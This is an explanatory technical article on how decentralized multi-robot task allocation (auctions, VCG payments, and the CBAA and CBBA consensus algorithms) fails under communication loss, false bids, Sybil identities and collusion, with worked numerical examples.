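# How decentralized task allocation among autonomous agents fails under attack and communication loss

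## What decentralized task allocation is and what counts as failure

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a team does which job, and in what order. The members, called agents, may be warehouse robots, survey drones, driverless vehicles or software. In a centralized system, one computer gathers every agent's position and condition, decides which agent does what, and sends out orders. In a decentralized system, each agent decides for itself what to do, based on its own sensors and whatever messages reach it, and the team's allocation is the combined result of those decisions.

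Roboticists have worked on the problem since the 1990s, usually with search and rescue, mining, farming or warehouses in mind. *A Systematic Literature Review of Distributed Multi-Agent Task Allocation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 studies of the distributed version alone. *A Survey of Hybrid Energy-Aware and Decentralized Game-Theoretic Approaches* (Hamidoğlu, Elghirani and colleagues, 2026) covers 151 studies from the wider field, most of them from 2021 or later.

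### Agents, tasks and objectives

In its simplest form the problem is a table of costs. Each row is an agent, each column a task, and the entry $C_{ij}$ is what it would cost agent $i$ to do task $j$, in meters, seconds or joules. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as

$$\min \sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ij}X_{ij}$$

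where $X_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ takes task $j$ and 0 otherwise, and each task goes to exactly one agent.

Many allocators maximize a score instead. *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) defines a robot's utility for a task as the expected quality of the work minus the expected resource cost, with a minimum of zero. A robot that offers quality 20 at cost 10 and one that offers quality 15 at cost 5 both score 10, so the allocator ranks them equally. Anything the designer leaves out of the score has no influence on which robot gets the task, and Gerkey and Matarić warn that the effects of such omissions can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic".

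A fixed table stops working once an agent does several tasks in a row, because the cost of a task then depends on where the agent has just been. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, a benchmark of six decentralized allocators, therefore give each robot an ordered list of targets $t_{i,1}, t_{i,2}, \dots$ and measure the whole route from its starting point $p_i$:

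$$L_i = d(p_i, t_{i,1}) + \sum_{k} d(t_{i,k}, t_{i,k+1})$$

The MinSum objective minimizes the total route length, $\sum_i L_i$. The MinMax objective minimizes the length of the longest single route, $\max_i L_i$, which roughly means finishing as early as possible if all robots move at the same speed.

MinSum and MinMax can lead to different plans even with two robots and two targets. For example, one robot starts at the 0-meter mark of a corridor and another at the 13-meter mark, with targets at 4 and 8 meters. If the first robot visits both targets, the team travels 8 meters in total, which is the best plan under MinSum. If each robot visits the target nearer to it, the total rises to 9 meters but no robot travels more than 5, which is the best plan under MinMax.

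### The standard classification

Gerkey and Matarić sort allocation problems along three axes, and the resulting combinations differ sharply in difficulty. Robots are single-task (ST) if they can do only one task at a time and multi-task (MT) if some can do several at once. Tasks are single-robot (SR) if each needs only one robot and multi-robot (MR) if some need several. Assignment is instantaneous (IA) if the allocator assigns tasks only for the present moment and time-extended (TA) if it plans a schedule.

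| Class | A case | How hard |
|---|---|---|
| ST-SR-IA | Soccer robots swapping roles about ten times a second | Exactly solvable in polynomial time |
| ST-SR-TA | Three robots working through ten independent inspections | Strongly NP-hard |
| ST-MR-IA | Robots splitting into groups, each group pushing one heavy box | Strongly NP-hard |
| ST-MR-TA | Parcels of several sizes leaving one depot, the larger ones needing more carriers | NP-hard |
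| MT-SR (IA or TA) | Robots that each run several sensing or computing jobs at once | Equivalent to the matching ST-MR class |
| MT-MR-IA | Patrol robots in an office block, each able to watch for only a few kinds of event | Strongly NP-hard |
| MT-MR-TA | The same office block, with an hourly check for open doors in one wing | Strongly NP-hard |

The scheme assumes that tasks are independent, which excludes many problems. When a robot explores a building, for example, the distance it travels to target C depends on whether it comes from A or B, so the problem becomes a version of the traveling salesperson problem with several salespeople. Korsah and colleagues' *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* extends the scheme with levels of dependency between tasks. Under this taxonomy, Lott and Honary's problem is ST-SR-TA with dependencies within each robot's schedule, a description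 that fits most teams whose work consists of visiting places.

### Why exact solutions are usually out of reach

Problems in the easiest class can be solved exactly and quickly. Gerkey and Matarić ran the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for one-to-one assignment, on a 700 MHz Pentium III, and it solved problems with tens of robots in under a millisecond and with 300 robots in under a second. Routing is harder. Kishimoto and Sturtevant (2008) point out in *Optimized Algorithms for Multi-Agent Routing* that both MinSum and MinMax routing are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Four robots can divide and order ten targets in about a billion ways, and fifty targets in more than $10^{68}$ ways.

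So practical systems approximate, most often with a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the best available agent-task pair and fixes it. On one-to-one assignment, this rule can lose up to half of the best possible utility. When tasks arrive one at a time and robots can't be reassigned, it guarantees only a third of the best possible utility, and no online rule can guarantee more. These are worst cases, and Gerkey and Matarić report that greedy allocation seems to do very well on ordinary robot problems, though their evidence was anecdotal. Execution adds problems beyond computing time. *Optimizing Coalition Formation Strategies for Scalable Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Arjun, Parlevliet et al., 2025) lists sensor noise, changing networks and hardware limits among the things that disrupt a carefully optimized plan once robots start to carry it out.

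### What a team gains and loses without a planner

A central planner is a single point of failure, and every agent has to stay in contact with it. Decentralized allocation removes that weakness and spreads the computation over the team. The best-known decentralized method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), in which agents claim lists of tasks and settle conflicts by comparing bids with their neighbors. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) gives resilience and scalability as CBBA's main attractions, but notes that when tasks appear or change mid-mission, the team has to reach agreement again quickly.

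Gerkey and Matarić judged in 2004 that for teams of fewer than about 200 robots, a centralized method with broadcast messages was probably a better choice than a decentralized one. The centralized method needs more messages than an auction but usually runs faster. However, their comparison assumed a perfect shared radio channel, and the cases of interest here involve imperfect ones.

Without a central planner, agents can act on different information. Suppose two robots each run the same exact solver to divide two tasks between them with the least total effort. Robot 1 needs 2 units of effort for task A and 5 for task B; robot 2 needs 3 and 4. Both conclude that robot 1 should take A and robot 2 should take B, for a total of 6. Robot 2 then moves, and now needs 1 unit for A and 6 for B. The best division is now the reverse, but the message with robot 2's new position gets lost. Robot 1 stays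 with A, robot 2 switches to A, and neither robot does B, even though both solvers worked correctly. Nguyen and colleagues identify this kind of inconsistency as the key challenge for decentralized methods, and it can occur without an attacker.

### Scores with diminishing returns

Many of the guarantees in this field hold only for submodular scores, meaning scores with diminishing returns. Suppose that photographing the north side of a collapsed building is worth 10 and photographing the east side is worth 8, but the pictures overlap, so that both together are worth 13. The east side adds 8 to an agent that holds no other task and only 3 to an agent that already has the north side. The added value is called the marginal gain. A score $f$ is submodular if, for every set of tasks $A$ contained in a larger set $B$, and every task $e$ outside $B$,

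$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\geq\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B).$$

*Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation* (2026) connects the property with agents that sense overlapping regions or collect correlated information. The property easily fails when the score includes travel. Suppose two targets are on the same road, 10 and 11 meters from a robot, each with a reward of 12, and the score is reward minus distance. The farther target is worth 1 on its own, but 11 to a robot already going to the nearer one, because it adds only 1 meter of travel.

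The same definition applies to adding agents to a task. In *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), several agents may track one moving target, and the score depends on the chance that at least one succeeds. Two agents with a 60 percent chance each reach 84 percent together, so the second adds 24 points where the first added 60. If each agent takes at most one task, and the score is submodular and never falls when agents join, then a greedy allocator that assigns agents to tasks one pair at a time gets at least half of the best possible score. The proof requires each choice to account for all earlier ones. Agents that hear only their neighbors can't do this, and several may commit at the same moment. For that situation, Liu and colleagues prove a weaker bound that the operator can compute from the record of a run.

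Their simulations suggest that the practical loss can be small. With up to five agents and ten tasks, over ten trials per setting, agents in full contact completed 98 percent of tasks with an average normalized utility of 0.721. Limiting radio range to 30 percent of the workspace's diameter lowered these figures to 96 percent and 0.717, but it was a mild test because it removed only about 16 percent of the communication links. A range of 10 percent removed 74 percent of the links, and completion fell to 89 percent and utility to 0.587. Accounting for diminishing returns mattered more than radio range. Removing the marginal-gain rule from the bidding at the 30 percent range lowered completion to 76 percent and utility to 0.427.

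### Threats, from weakest to strongest

A crashed agent stops working and stops sending messages. This is the mildest threat, but even a crash can make it impossible for the remaining agents to finish every task. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (Aziz, Pal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two robots and three tasks. One robot can only push and has 4 units of effort; the other can push or pull and has 6. The tasks need 6 units of pushing and 4 of pulling. Together the robots have exactly the 10 units required, so if either crashes at the start, the other cannot complete all three tasks.

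A lossy network drops or delays messages at random, in bursts, or more often as distance grows. A jammer deliberately causes losses by transmitting noise. It can choose the link and the moment at which a loss does the most harm, but it can't change what a message contains.

A self-interested agent belongs to the team and sends well-formed messages, but it misreports its costs or abilities when doing so benefits it. Hamidoğlu and colleagues recommend non-cooperative game theory for robots with conflicting goals. Such analysis is possible because the agent's own interest limits what it will do.

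A spoofer outside the group may want only to disrupt it. It makes agents believe or report a false state, for example by faking the satellite signals a drone uses to navigate or sending messages under a real robot's name. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) classes message injection and the replay of old messages as attacks on links rather than on the agents themselves.

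A Byzantine agent is a member of the group that may behave in any way. It can tell one neighbor that it has taken a task and another that it hasn't, or behave correctly until misbehaving would do the most harm. The term covers both hacked and badly broken agents, since the two can look the same from outside.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many agents. Researchers first described the attack in peer-to-peer computer networks. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026) distinguishes false identities that act at the same time from those that appear one after another. Simultaneous identities can outvote honest agents, while successive ones let an attacker return under a new name after the team has excluded the old one. Sybil attacks can therefore undermine any defense that relies on an honest majority. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform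 Exclusion Using Trust* points out that such a defense also cannot help two robots that meet alone.

The order is only rough. A Byzantine agent can imitate a crashed or a selfish one, so a defense that tolerates one Byzantine member also tolerates one crash. But it may give no protection against a jammer, which is outside the team and can block every link at once.

### What counts as failure

Lott and Honary's definitions imply three kinds of failure in the allocation itself. An allocation is conflict-free if no two agents claim the same task, viable if it also covers every task, and stable if it then stays unchanged while the agents keep communicating. In their tests, an allocation counted as stable if the same ordered routes appeared at three consecutive checks and then held for ten more rounds, with a cutoff at round 500. This is a practical approximation of stability, since an allocation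 could in principle hold for thirteen rounds and change on the fourteenth.

A task claimed by two agents breaks the first condition, at least when one agent is enough. In the tracking model of Liu and colleagues, assigning two agents to one target is not a failure, but the marginal gain is smaller. A task that no agent claims breaks the second condition. The third is broken when agents keep swapping tasks and the allocation never settles, even though each swap may look like an improvement to the agents that make it.

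The remaining two failures can occur even when all three conditions hold. First, a task may be claimed but not done, because the agent that won it crashed, lied about its position or ran out of power. Second, a valid allocation may optimize the wrong objective. For example, the corridor plan that sends one robot 8 meters while the other stands idle is optimal under MinSum, but it is a poor plan if someone is waiting for rescue at the second target.

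Protocol failures are different from mission failures. A protocol fails when the agents' messages and rules don't produce what its designers promised, such as a conflict-free allocation. A mission fails when the work isn't done or isn't what the operator needed. Either can happen without the other. In Lott and Honary's simulations, a lost completion report can send a second robot to a target that a teammate has already visited. Coordination has failed, but the team still finishes, with some wasted travel.

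The opposite failure, in which a task has an owner that can't finish it, is harder to notice. When Liu and colleagues removed the rule that an agent may bid only on tasks it has the energy for, utility in the simulation barely moved, from 0.717 to 0.710, and 93 percent of tasks were still completed. Yet the allocator made an average of 62 assignments per run that exceeded an agent's remaining energy, with wide variation between runs. On real batteries, the agents couldn't finish those tasks. The usual guarantees cover whether agents agree on an assignment, not whether they then carry it out. For example, *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009), which introduced CBBA, proves that under certain assumptions about the score the agents converge on a conflict-free assignment.

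## Auctions and dishonest bids

In a task auction, one agent offers a task, other agents bid the effort they estimate it would take them, and the lowest bidder gets the task. Auctions need little radio traffic because each agent condenses what it knows about its position, battery and route into one number, and little computing time because all agents can calculate their bids at the same time. But an agent that receives a bid of 4 can't tell from the number whether the bid is accurate, or whether the bidder intends to do the task at all.

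### The Contract Net protocol

Reid Smith introduced the Contract Net protocol in 1980, using a network of sensors as the example. The agent with a task to give away acts as the manager, and the agents that might do it are the contractors. Any agent can take either role, and a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the parts. FIPA, a standards body for software agents, later defined a version with fixed messages, which *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) describes:

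1. The manager sends out a call for proposals, which describes the task and any conditions on how to do it. It may set a deadline for replies.
2. Each contractor either sends a proposal, with the terms on which it would do the task, or refuses.
3. The manager accepts one or more proposals and rejects the others. A contractor that misses the deadline counts as rejected.
4. The chosen contractor does the task and reports that it has finished, with a result if there is one, or that it has failed.

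The manager has to take both the contractor's proposal and its final report on trust. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025), which proposes a successor to Contract Net for AI agents, criticizes Contract Net for lacking thorough ways to verify what contractors claim they can do and to protect messages from tampering.

The original protocol also has no penalty for backing out, so a selfish contractor can bid on every task, win several and carry out only the most profitable ones. Tuomas Sandholm extended the protocol in 1993 for TRACONET, a system in which the dispatch centers of different haulage companies cooperate on vehicle routing. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (2021) describes how a manager can cut the reward of an agent that breaks a contract. Penalties can also hurt honest agents, since one that bids on several tasks may win more than it can do.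 A 1998 variant by Aknine lets agents bid on several tasks without that risk, but it also makes penalties a weaker deterrent.

### Sequential single-item auctions

Contract Net does not specify how a robot should calculate its bid, which matters when doing one task makes another easier or harder. Suppose ten robots stand in a row, each 100 meters from the target in front of it, and neighboring targets are 1 meter apart. If the team auctions all ten targets separately and at the same time, each robot makes the lowest bid on its own target, so all ten set out and travel a total of 1,000 meters. One robot could have visited all ten targets in 109 meters. *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) uses the general form of this example to prove that parallel auctions can be worse than the best plan by an arbitrarily large factor.

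A sequential single-item auction sells one target per round. Every robot $r$ bids on every unsold target $t$, and its bid is the distance that the target would add to its best route:

$$\text{bid}(r,t) = PC(r,\, T(r)\cup\{t\}) - PC(r,\, T(r))$$

Here $T(r)$ is the set of targets the robot has already won, and $PC$ is the length of its shortest path through a set of targets. The lowest bid in the whole team wins, and the next round begins. In the row of ten targets, the robot that wins the first must travel 100 meters to reach it. It then bids about 1 meter for each next target, while the others still bid about 100, so it wins the whole row and travels about 109 meters.

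The robots don't need an auctioneer if every robot hears every bid, because each can pick out the lowest one itself. Koenig and colleagues also show that a robot needs to announce only its lowest bid, and to bid again only when a robot wins the target it bid on. The number of bids is then at most the number of targets times the number of robots. To avoid solving a traveling salesperson problem for each bid, a robot can try the new target at every position in its existing route and keep the shortest route that results.

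Auctions that sell one item at a time are still used. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) accepts only one bid per round because, when tasks interact, several bids that are each an improvement can together bring less benefit than the sum of their individual benefits.

### How far from the best plan an auction can end

*Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) gave the first theoretical guarantees for a range of bidding rules and team objectives. For MinSum, a sequential auction never produces a total distance more than twice the optimum. The guarantee for MinMax is much weaker. Kishimoto and Sturtevant give the factor as $2n$ for $n$ robots under a closely related bidding rule, so with five robots the longest route could be ten times as long as necessary. They add that auctions usually come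 much closer to the optimum than these worst cases.

The MinSum bound assumes that the terrain is known, that travel costs are the same for every robot and in both directions, and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). The proof depends on this last assumption. *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (Clinch, Wood and Manzie, 2023) analyzes a simplified auction for which the argument is easiest to follow. In this auction, a robot's bid on a target is the distance from that target to the robot's starting position or to a target it has already won, whichever is nearest.

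The winning bids then correspond to a set of links that connects every target to some robot with the smallest possible total length. The routes in the best plan also connect every target to some robot, so their total length is at least that of the links. Each robot could visit its targets by walking along each of its links once in each direction, which would take twice the links' length. By the triangle inequality, skipping places it has already visited can't lengthen the walk. The auction's plan is therefore at most twice as long as the best one.

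Koenig and colleagues show that the factor can reach at least 1.5. In one example, robot 1 is at the start of a corridor, target 1 is at 1 meter, robot 2 is at 2 meters and target 2 is at 3 meters. Both robots bid 1 for target 1. If robot 2 wins the tie, it can add target 2 by traveling 2 more meters, whereas robot 1 would have to travel 3. Robot 2 therefore wins both targets and travels 3 meters. If each robot had visited one target, they would have traveled 2 meters in total.

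### Small cost errors

These guarantees limit the length of the plan, but they don't ensure that the same robots win when costs change slightly. Clinch and colleagues worked out how much each cost can change before the auction picks different winners, or the same winners in a different order. In their example, two robots share three tasks on a map with one obstacle. Robot 1 wins task 1 at a cost of 9.34 and then adds task 2, which is 4 units farther on. Robot 2 wins task 3 with a bid of 10.00, just below robot 1's bid of 10.05.

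If all costs can change at once, the winning bid and the runner-up can each use only part of the gap between them. The result is guaranteed only if robot 2's cost for task 3 rises by no more than 0.02 and robot 1's cost for task 1 by no more than 0.25. Clinch and colleagues then considered a case where the obstacle was farther east than the map showed. Robot 1's cost for task 1 became 10.18, well beyond the tolerance, and a new auction gave all three tasks to robot 2. The method is conservative, so it can raise an alarm even when the final routes would stay the same. It is fast enough to run before a mission. With 10 robots and 100 tasks, the auction took an average of 6 milliseconds and the sensitivity analysis about 760.

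A gap that small also lets a robot win a task with a slightly false bid. Robot 1 could take task 3 by bidding 9.99 instead of an honest 10.05. The team's total would rise only from 23.34 to 23.39 if Robot 1 then did the task, but the task would remain undone if it didn't. The harm from a false bid depends mainly on what the winner does afterward, and much less on the size of the lie.

### One robot that bids zero

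Three robots and two tasks are enough to show the effect. Each robot can take one task, and the costs are as follows.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Robot 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Robot 3 | 10 | 10 |

The best plan gives B to robot 1 and A to robot 2, at a total cost of 7. An auction that accepts the lowest bid first gives A to robot 1 for 2. Robot 1 is then full, so B goes to robot 2 for 9, and the total is 11. All the bids are honest, so the loss of 4 comes entirely from the greedy rule.

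Suppose an attacker controls robot 3, bids 0 on both tasks and does neither. Robot 3 wins one task, robot 1 wins the other, and robot 2 stays idle although it could have done the task robot 3 won. Without the one-task limit, robot 3 wins both tasks and neither gets done. In the honest case, lifting the limit would have helped, because robot 1 would have done both tasks for 6, assuming the costs add up.

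A better optimizer doesn't solve the problem. An exact solver that receives the same false bids assigns B to robot 3 and A to robot 1, for an apparent total of 2. This allocation is optimal for those bids, but B is never done. An attacker can get the same result by giving the robot a false position, so that the robot itself calculates a false bid.

### Payments that reward honest bids

Researchers who study robot auctions have often assumed that robots bid honestly. In *Tutorial on Auction-Based Agent Coordination at AAAI 2006*, Dias, Jones and colleagues (2006) write, "Robots don't game the system". Koenig and colleagues likewise argue that strategic behavior doesn't arise, because the designer controls both the auction and the robots' preferences. This assumption is reasonable for a fleet with one owner and intact software, but not for rival delivery companies that share work or for a fleet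 in which one robot has been hacked.

Economists have studied the case of rival companies for decades in a field called mechanism design. They design rules that lead to a good result even when agents have private information and their own interests. Chremos and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering*, trace the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who argued that a self-interested agent won't report private information truthfully unless it gains by doing so.

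In an ordinary first-price auction, the winner receives what it bid, so an agent can gain by bidding above its true cost. If only task A were auctioned, robot 1 could do it for 2, but it would earn more by bidding just under 3, which would still beat robot 2. A second-price auction, also known as a Vickrey auction, gives the task to the lowest bidder but pays it the second-lowest bid. An agent then does best by bidding its true cost, whatever the others do. Robot 1 receives 3 whether it bids 1, 2 or 2.9, because its own bid affects only whether it wins. If it bid above 3, it would lose the task and a profit of 1. If robot 2 bid 1, it would win but receive only robot 1's bid of 2 for a task that costs it 3.

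The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this idea to several tasks. The agents report their costs, and a center computes the cheapest allocation and pays each winner $i$

$$p_i = C_{-i} - \sum_{j\neq i} c_j$$

where $C_{-i}$ is the lowest total cost the others could have achieved without agent $i$, and the sum is what the others' tasks cost in the chosen allocation. In the three-robot example, the center chooses the plan that costs 7. Without robot 1, the best plan would give A to robot 2 and B to robot 3, for 13. Robot 2's task costs 3 in the chosen plan, so robot 1 receives $13 - 3 = 10$ and keeps a profit of 6 after doing task B. By the same calculation, robot 2 receives 8 and keeps 5.

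Robot 1's profit is 13 minus the true cost of the whole plan. It can't change the 13, so it earns the most when the center finds the cheapest plan, which requires honest figures. If robot 1 tried to keep the easier task A by claiming that B would cost it 100, the center would give A to robot 1 and B to robot 2. Robot 1 would receive 4, and its profit would fall from 6 to 2.

For this protection, the center pays 18 for work that costs 7, and it has to find the exact optimum, which is usually infeasible for routing. If the center applied the same payment formula to the lowest-bid-first auction, robots could again profit by lying. An honest robot 1 would win A and make a profit of 2. If it claimed that A cost 5, robot 2 would win A, robot 1 would get B, and robot 1's profit would rise to 6. This lie would improve the team's plan, but the center could no longer rely on the bids. The fast greedy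 auctions that suit robots are therefore not automatically truthful, even with VCG payments.

### Why payments don't stop a saboteur

Chremos and Malikopoulos list as one of game theory's key assumptions that agents are rational, meaning each acts to increase its own payoff. *Applications of Economic and Pricing Models for Wireless Network Security* (Luong, Hoang and colleagues, 2017) describes this assumption as a common limitation of economic defenses because it doesn't always hold.

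Under VCG, robot 3's zero bids win it task B and a payment of 5. That is the other robots' cost of doing both tasks without robot 3, which is 7, minus robot 1's cost of 2 for task A. Robot 3's true cost for B is 10, so an agent that cared about profit and intended to do the work would lose 5 and wouldn't bid this way. A saboteur never does the work. If the center pays on award, the saboteur collects 5 for nothing, and a greedy agent would be tempted to do the same. If the center pays on completion, the saboteur gets nothing, but that doesn't deter it, and the task still isn't done.

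In a fleet with one owner, payments are usually only bookkeeping. Dias and colleagues point out that robots have no inherent preferences and that designers assign their utilities to serve the team's objective. An attacker who takes over a robot can ignore the utility function along with the rest of its software. The robot's owner, who may be the victim of the attack, would have to pay any real fines.

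### Collusion, false names and corrupt auctioneers

Truthful payment rules protect against an agent that lies alone under its own name, but two agents that cooperate can still cheat. In the second-price auction for task A, robot 2 could agree to bid 10 instead of 3. Robot 1 would still win, but it would receive 10, and the two could split the extra 7. The right robot still does the work but the buyer overpays, so this collusion matters mostly where payments are in real money. Luong and colleagues describe a different scheme in auctions for radio channels, where VCG prices can be so low that bidders who would have lost cooperate to win the channels and sublet them.

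One agent can also bid under several names. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues studied such false-name bids in internet auctions and showed that VCG doesn't prevent them when bidders can bid on combinations of items. Suppose a buyer needs two jobs done at a remote site. Truck X can do either job or both for 10, because nearly all of the cost is the trip. Truck Y would need 12 for both, so X wins if both bid honestly. But if Y registers as two trucks, each offering to do one of the jobs for 0, both fake trucks win. If either one were missing, the buyer would have to send X for 10, so VCG pays each of them 10. Y collects 20, spends 12 and keeps 8, although X could have done the work for less.

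A robot can also use false names to get around the one-task limit in the three-robot example. Robot 3 could bid as both itself and an invented robot 4, win both tasks and do neither. Payments meant to encourage truthful bids depend on a reliable link between names and agents, and detecting fake identities is a separate problem from designing the auction.

The auctioneer may be dishonest too. In a sealed-bid auction, the bidders don't see each other's bids, so a corrupt auctioneer can report a second-lowest bid of 9 when it was 3 and share the surplus with the winner. Luong and colleagues call this bid-rigging. An auctioneer can also sabotage the auction without a partner, by giving the task to the least suitable robot or telling every bidder that another one has won.

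Even an honest auctioneer can break down. *Multi-robot Coordination and Task Allocation* (Ramamoorthy, 2012) outlines how the other robots recover. They have to notice that a robot has gone silent, confirm that it is dead, find out which tasks it held and repair any subcontracts. If no other robot will take a task, its original owner has to do it. Because recovery starts only when a robot goes silent, a saboteur can avoid triggering it by continuing to send favorable progress reports.

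These attacks are supported by different kinds of evidence. The zero bid and the two-name truck follow from the rules by arithmetic, so they work against any system that applies those rules without further checks. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (Mirzaei and Esposito, 2014) shows in a formal model that repeated bidding can defeat auctions without an auctioneer. Luong and colleagues' table defines false-name bidding, collusion and bid-rigging and lists their likely consequences, but it doesn't record attacks on robots.

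Threat catalogs for AI agents are based less on demonstrated attacks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) used a generative AI model to look for weaknesses in descriptions of multi-agent systems, which produced about 1,700 candidate threats. One certified professional reviewed them, and the final taxonomy has 193 main items. In the next phase, the researchers plan to separate threats that attackers already use from those backed only by an argument or a proof of concept, and from those they merely expect. A catalog entry can give a tester something to try, but it isn't evidence that an attack works.

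### Pricing in the chance of failure

VCG treats every winner as certain to deliver. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two data centers. One charges £10 and always succeeds, and the other charges £5 but succeeds only 10 percent of the time. An auction that chooses by cost alone picks the second. If the buyer paid £5 for every attempt, one success would cost £50 on average.

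Bidders can lie about their chance of success as well as their cost, so asking for both is not enough. Payment by results can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the job is worth £40 to the buyer. The winner receives £40 if it delivers and nothing if it fails, and in both cases the buyer deducts the net benefit it could have expected without that bidder. If the unreliable center claimed to be certain of success, it would win, but the buyer would deduct £30, because the reliable center offered work worth £40 for £10. The unreliable center would gain £10 the one time in ten it succeeded and owe £30 the other nine times. After its own £5 of costs, it would lose an average of £31 per job, so it does better to admit its failure rate and lose the auction.

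An earlier mechanism by Porter and colleagues considers only what bidders report about their own chances of success. Ramchurn and colleagues object that a contractor may sincerely believe it has done a job that the customer considers a failure. Their mechanisms therefore combine the bidder's own estimate with other agents' experience, so a customer who has hired a contractor ten times can also use the record of another who has hired it fifty times. Agents could exploit this, because one agent's report now affects another's chance of winning. Ramchurn and colleagues prove that honest reporting is still the best strategy in their setting. The proof requires payments that depend on whether the task succeeds, and agents with no direct stake in who else gets the work. A competitor that benefits when its rival loses a contract doesn't meet the second condition.

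Finding the best allocation is NP-complete. Ramchurn and colleagues' program needed up to a minute for 50 agents and 6 tasks, and hours for 70 agents and 8 tasks. The program also runs at a center that collects all the agents' reports, so the team loses much of the benefit of decentralizing.

An auction that accounts for the risk of failure protects against sabotage in two ways that VCG alone doesn't. A robot that repeatedly wins tasks and abandons them gets a low success estimate and stops winning, even if it bids 0. Fines for failure also make each act of sabotage cost money, if the center holds a deposit it can keep. Both defenses work only after the first failures. If an attacker takes over a robot with a long, clean record, the robot still has a high success estimate, and the first tasks it wins after that are lost.

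## Agreement on winning bids and why it can fail to settle

A robot auction can work without an auctioneer if every robot receives every bid. But when a team is spread over a large area, a robot's radio may reach only its nearest teammates, and bids from the far side arrive late, through several relays. Brunet (2008), in *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, introduced a family of algorithms for this situation, and Choi and colleagues published the two main ones a year later. Each agent takes at most one task in the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA) and can take several in the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). Every agent keeps its own copy of the auction results and corrects it against its neighbors' copies until all the copies match. In these algorithms, a bid is the value of a task if the bidder does it, so the highest bid wins.

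### One task per agent

In CBAA, each agent keeps a table of the highest bid it knows of for each task. An agent without a task claims the one it scores highest among those where its score beats the bid in the table. The agents then swap tables with their neighbors and keep the highest bid for each task, which is called max-consensus. An agent that finds a higher bid on its own task gives the task up and looks for another.

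Suppose three agents stand in a line. Agent 2, in the middle, can talk to both others, but agents 1 and 3 can't hear each other. Their scores are as follows.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Agents 1 and 3 both claim A, with bids of 8 and 9, and agent 2 claims B with a bid of 6. In the first exchange, agent 2 learns of both bids on A. Agent 1 receives only the table agent 2 had before the exchange, which contained no bid on A, so it still counts A as its own. In the second exchange, it learns of agent 3's bid of 9 and gives A up. Its bid of 5 for B doesn't beat agent 2's 6, so it claims C with a bid of 1, and nothing changes after that. If agent 1 had set out after the first exchange, it and agent 3 would both have traveled to A.

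The final allocation is worth 16, while the best one, in which agent 1 does A and agent 3 does C, is worth 21. The agents lost those 5 points because they followed a greedy rule, and an auctioneer who always accepted the highest remaining bid would have lost them too. Brunet proves that CBAA always reaches at least half of the best possible total.

### Bundles and released tasks

Agents could plan several tasks by running CBAA repeatedly, but in Brunet's simulations CBBA gave much better plans and settled faster. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) explain in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* that CBBA requires each agent to store more information.

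| Each agent stores | Contents | Shared with neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle | The tasks it claims, in the order it added them | No |
| Path and times | The same tasks in the order it will do them, with planned times | No |
| Winning bids | The highest valid bid it knows of for each task | Yes |
| Winners | The agent that made each of those bids | Yes |
| Timestamps | When it last had news of each other agent | Yes |

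To build its bundle, an agent tries each task at every position in its path and calculates how much the task would add to its score. This marginal gain is its bid. Among the tasks where its bid would win, the agent picks the one with the highest gain, adds it to the end of the bundle and repeats until the bundle is full or it can't win any more tasks.

An agent that is outbid on a task must release that task and every task it added to its bundle afterward, because it calculated the later bids on the assumption that it would do the lost one. In the earlier example of the collapsed building, pictures of the east side are worth 8 alone but only 3 to a drone that also photographs the north side. If the drone loses the north side but keeps its bid of 3 on the east side, a teammate could win that too by bidding 4. Releasing both tasks lets the drone bid 8 on the east side.

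The timestamps are needed because agents can release tasks they have bid on. If agents always kept the highest bid they had heard, a withdrawn bid would circulate forever, and the task would stay assigned to an agent that no longer planned to do it. Timestamps let an agent replace an old high bid with newer information.

### Why diminishing returns make the bids settle

With a submodular score, no task becomes more valuable because an agent already holds others, so an agent's first bid is its highest. The highest first bid in the team is therefore the highest bid anyone will make on any task, and nobody can outbid it. The bidder won't release the task either, because no earlier task in its bundle can be lost. The bid is final once every agent has received it. The highest bid on the remaining tasks then becomes final for the same reason, and so on until the last task.

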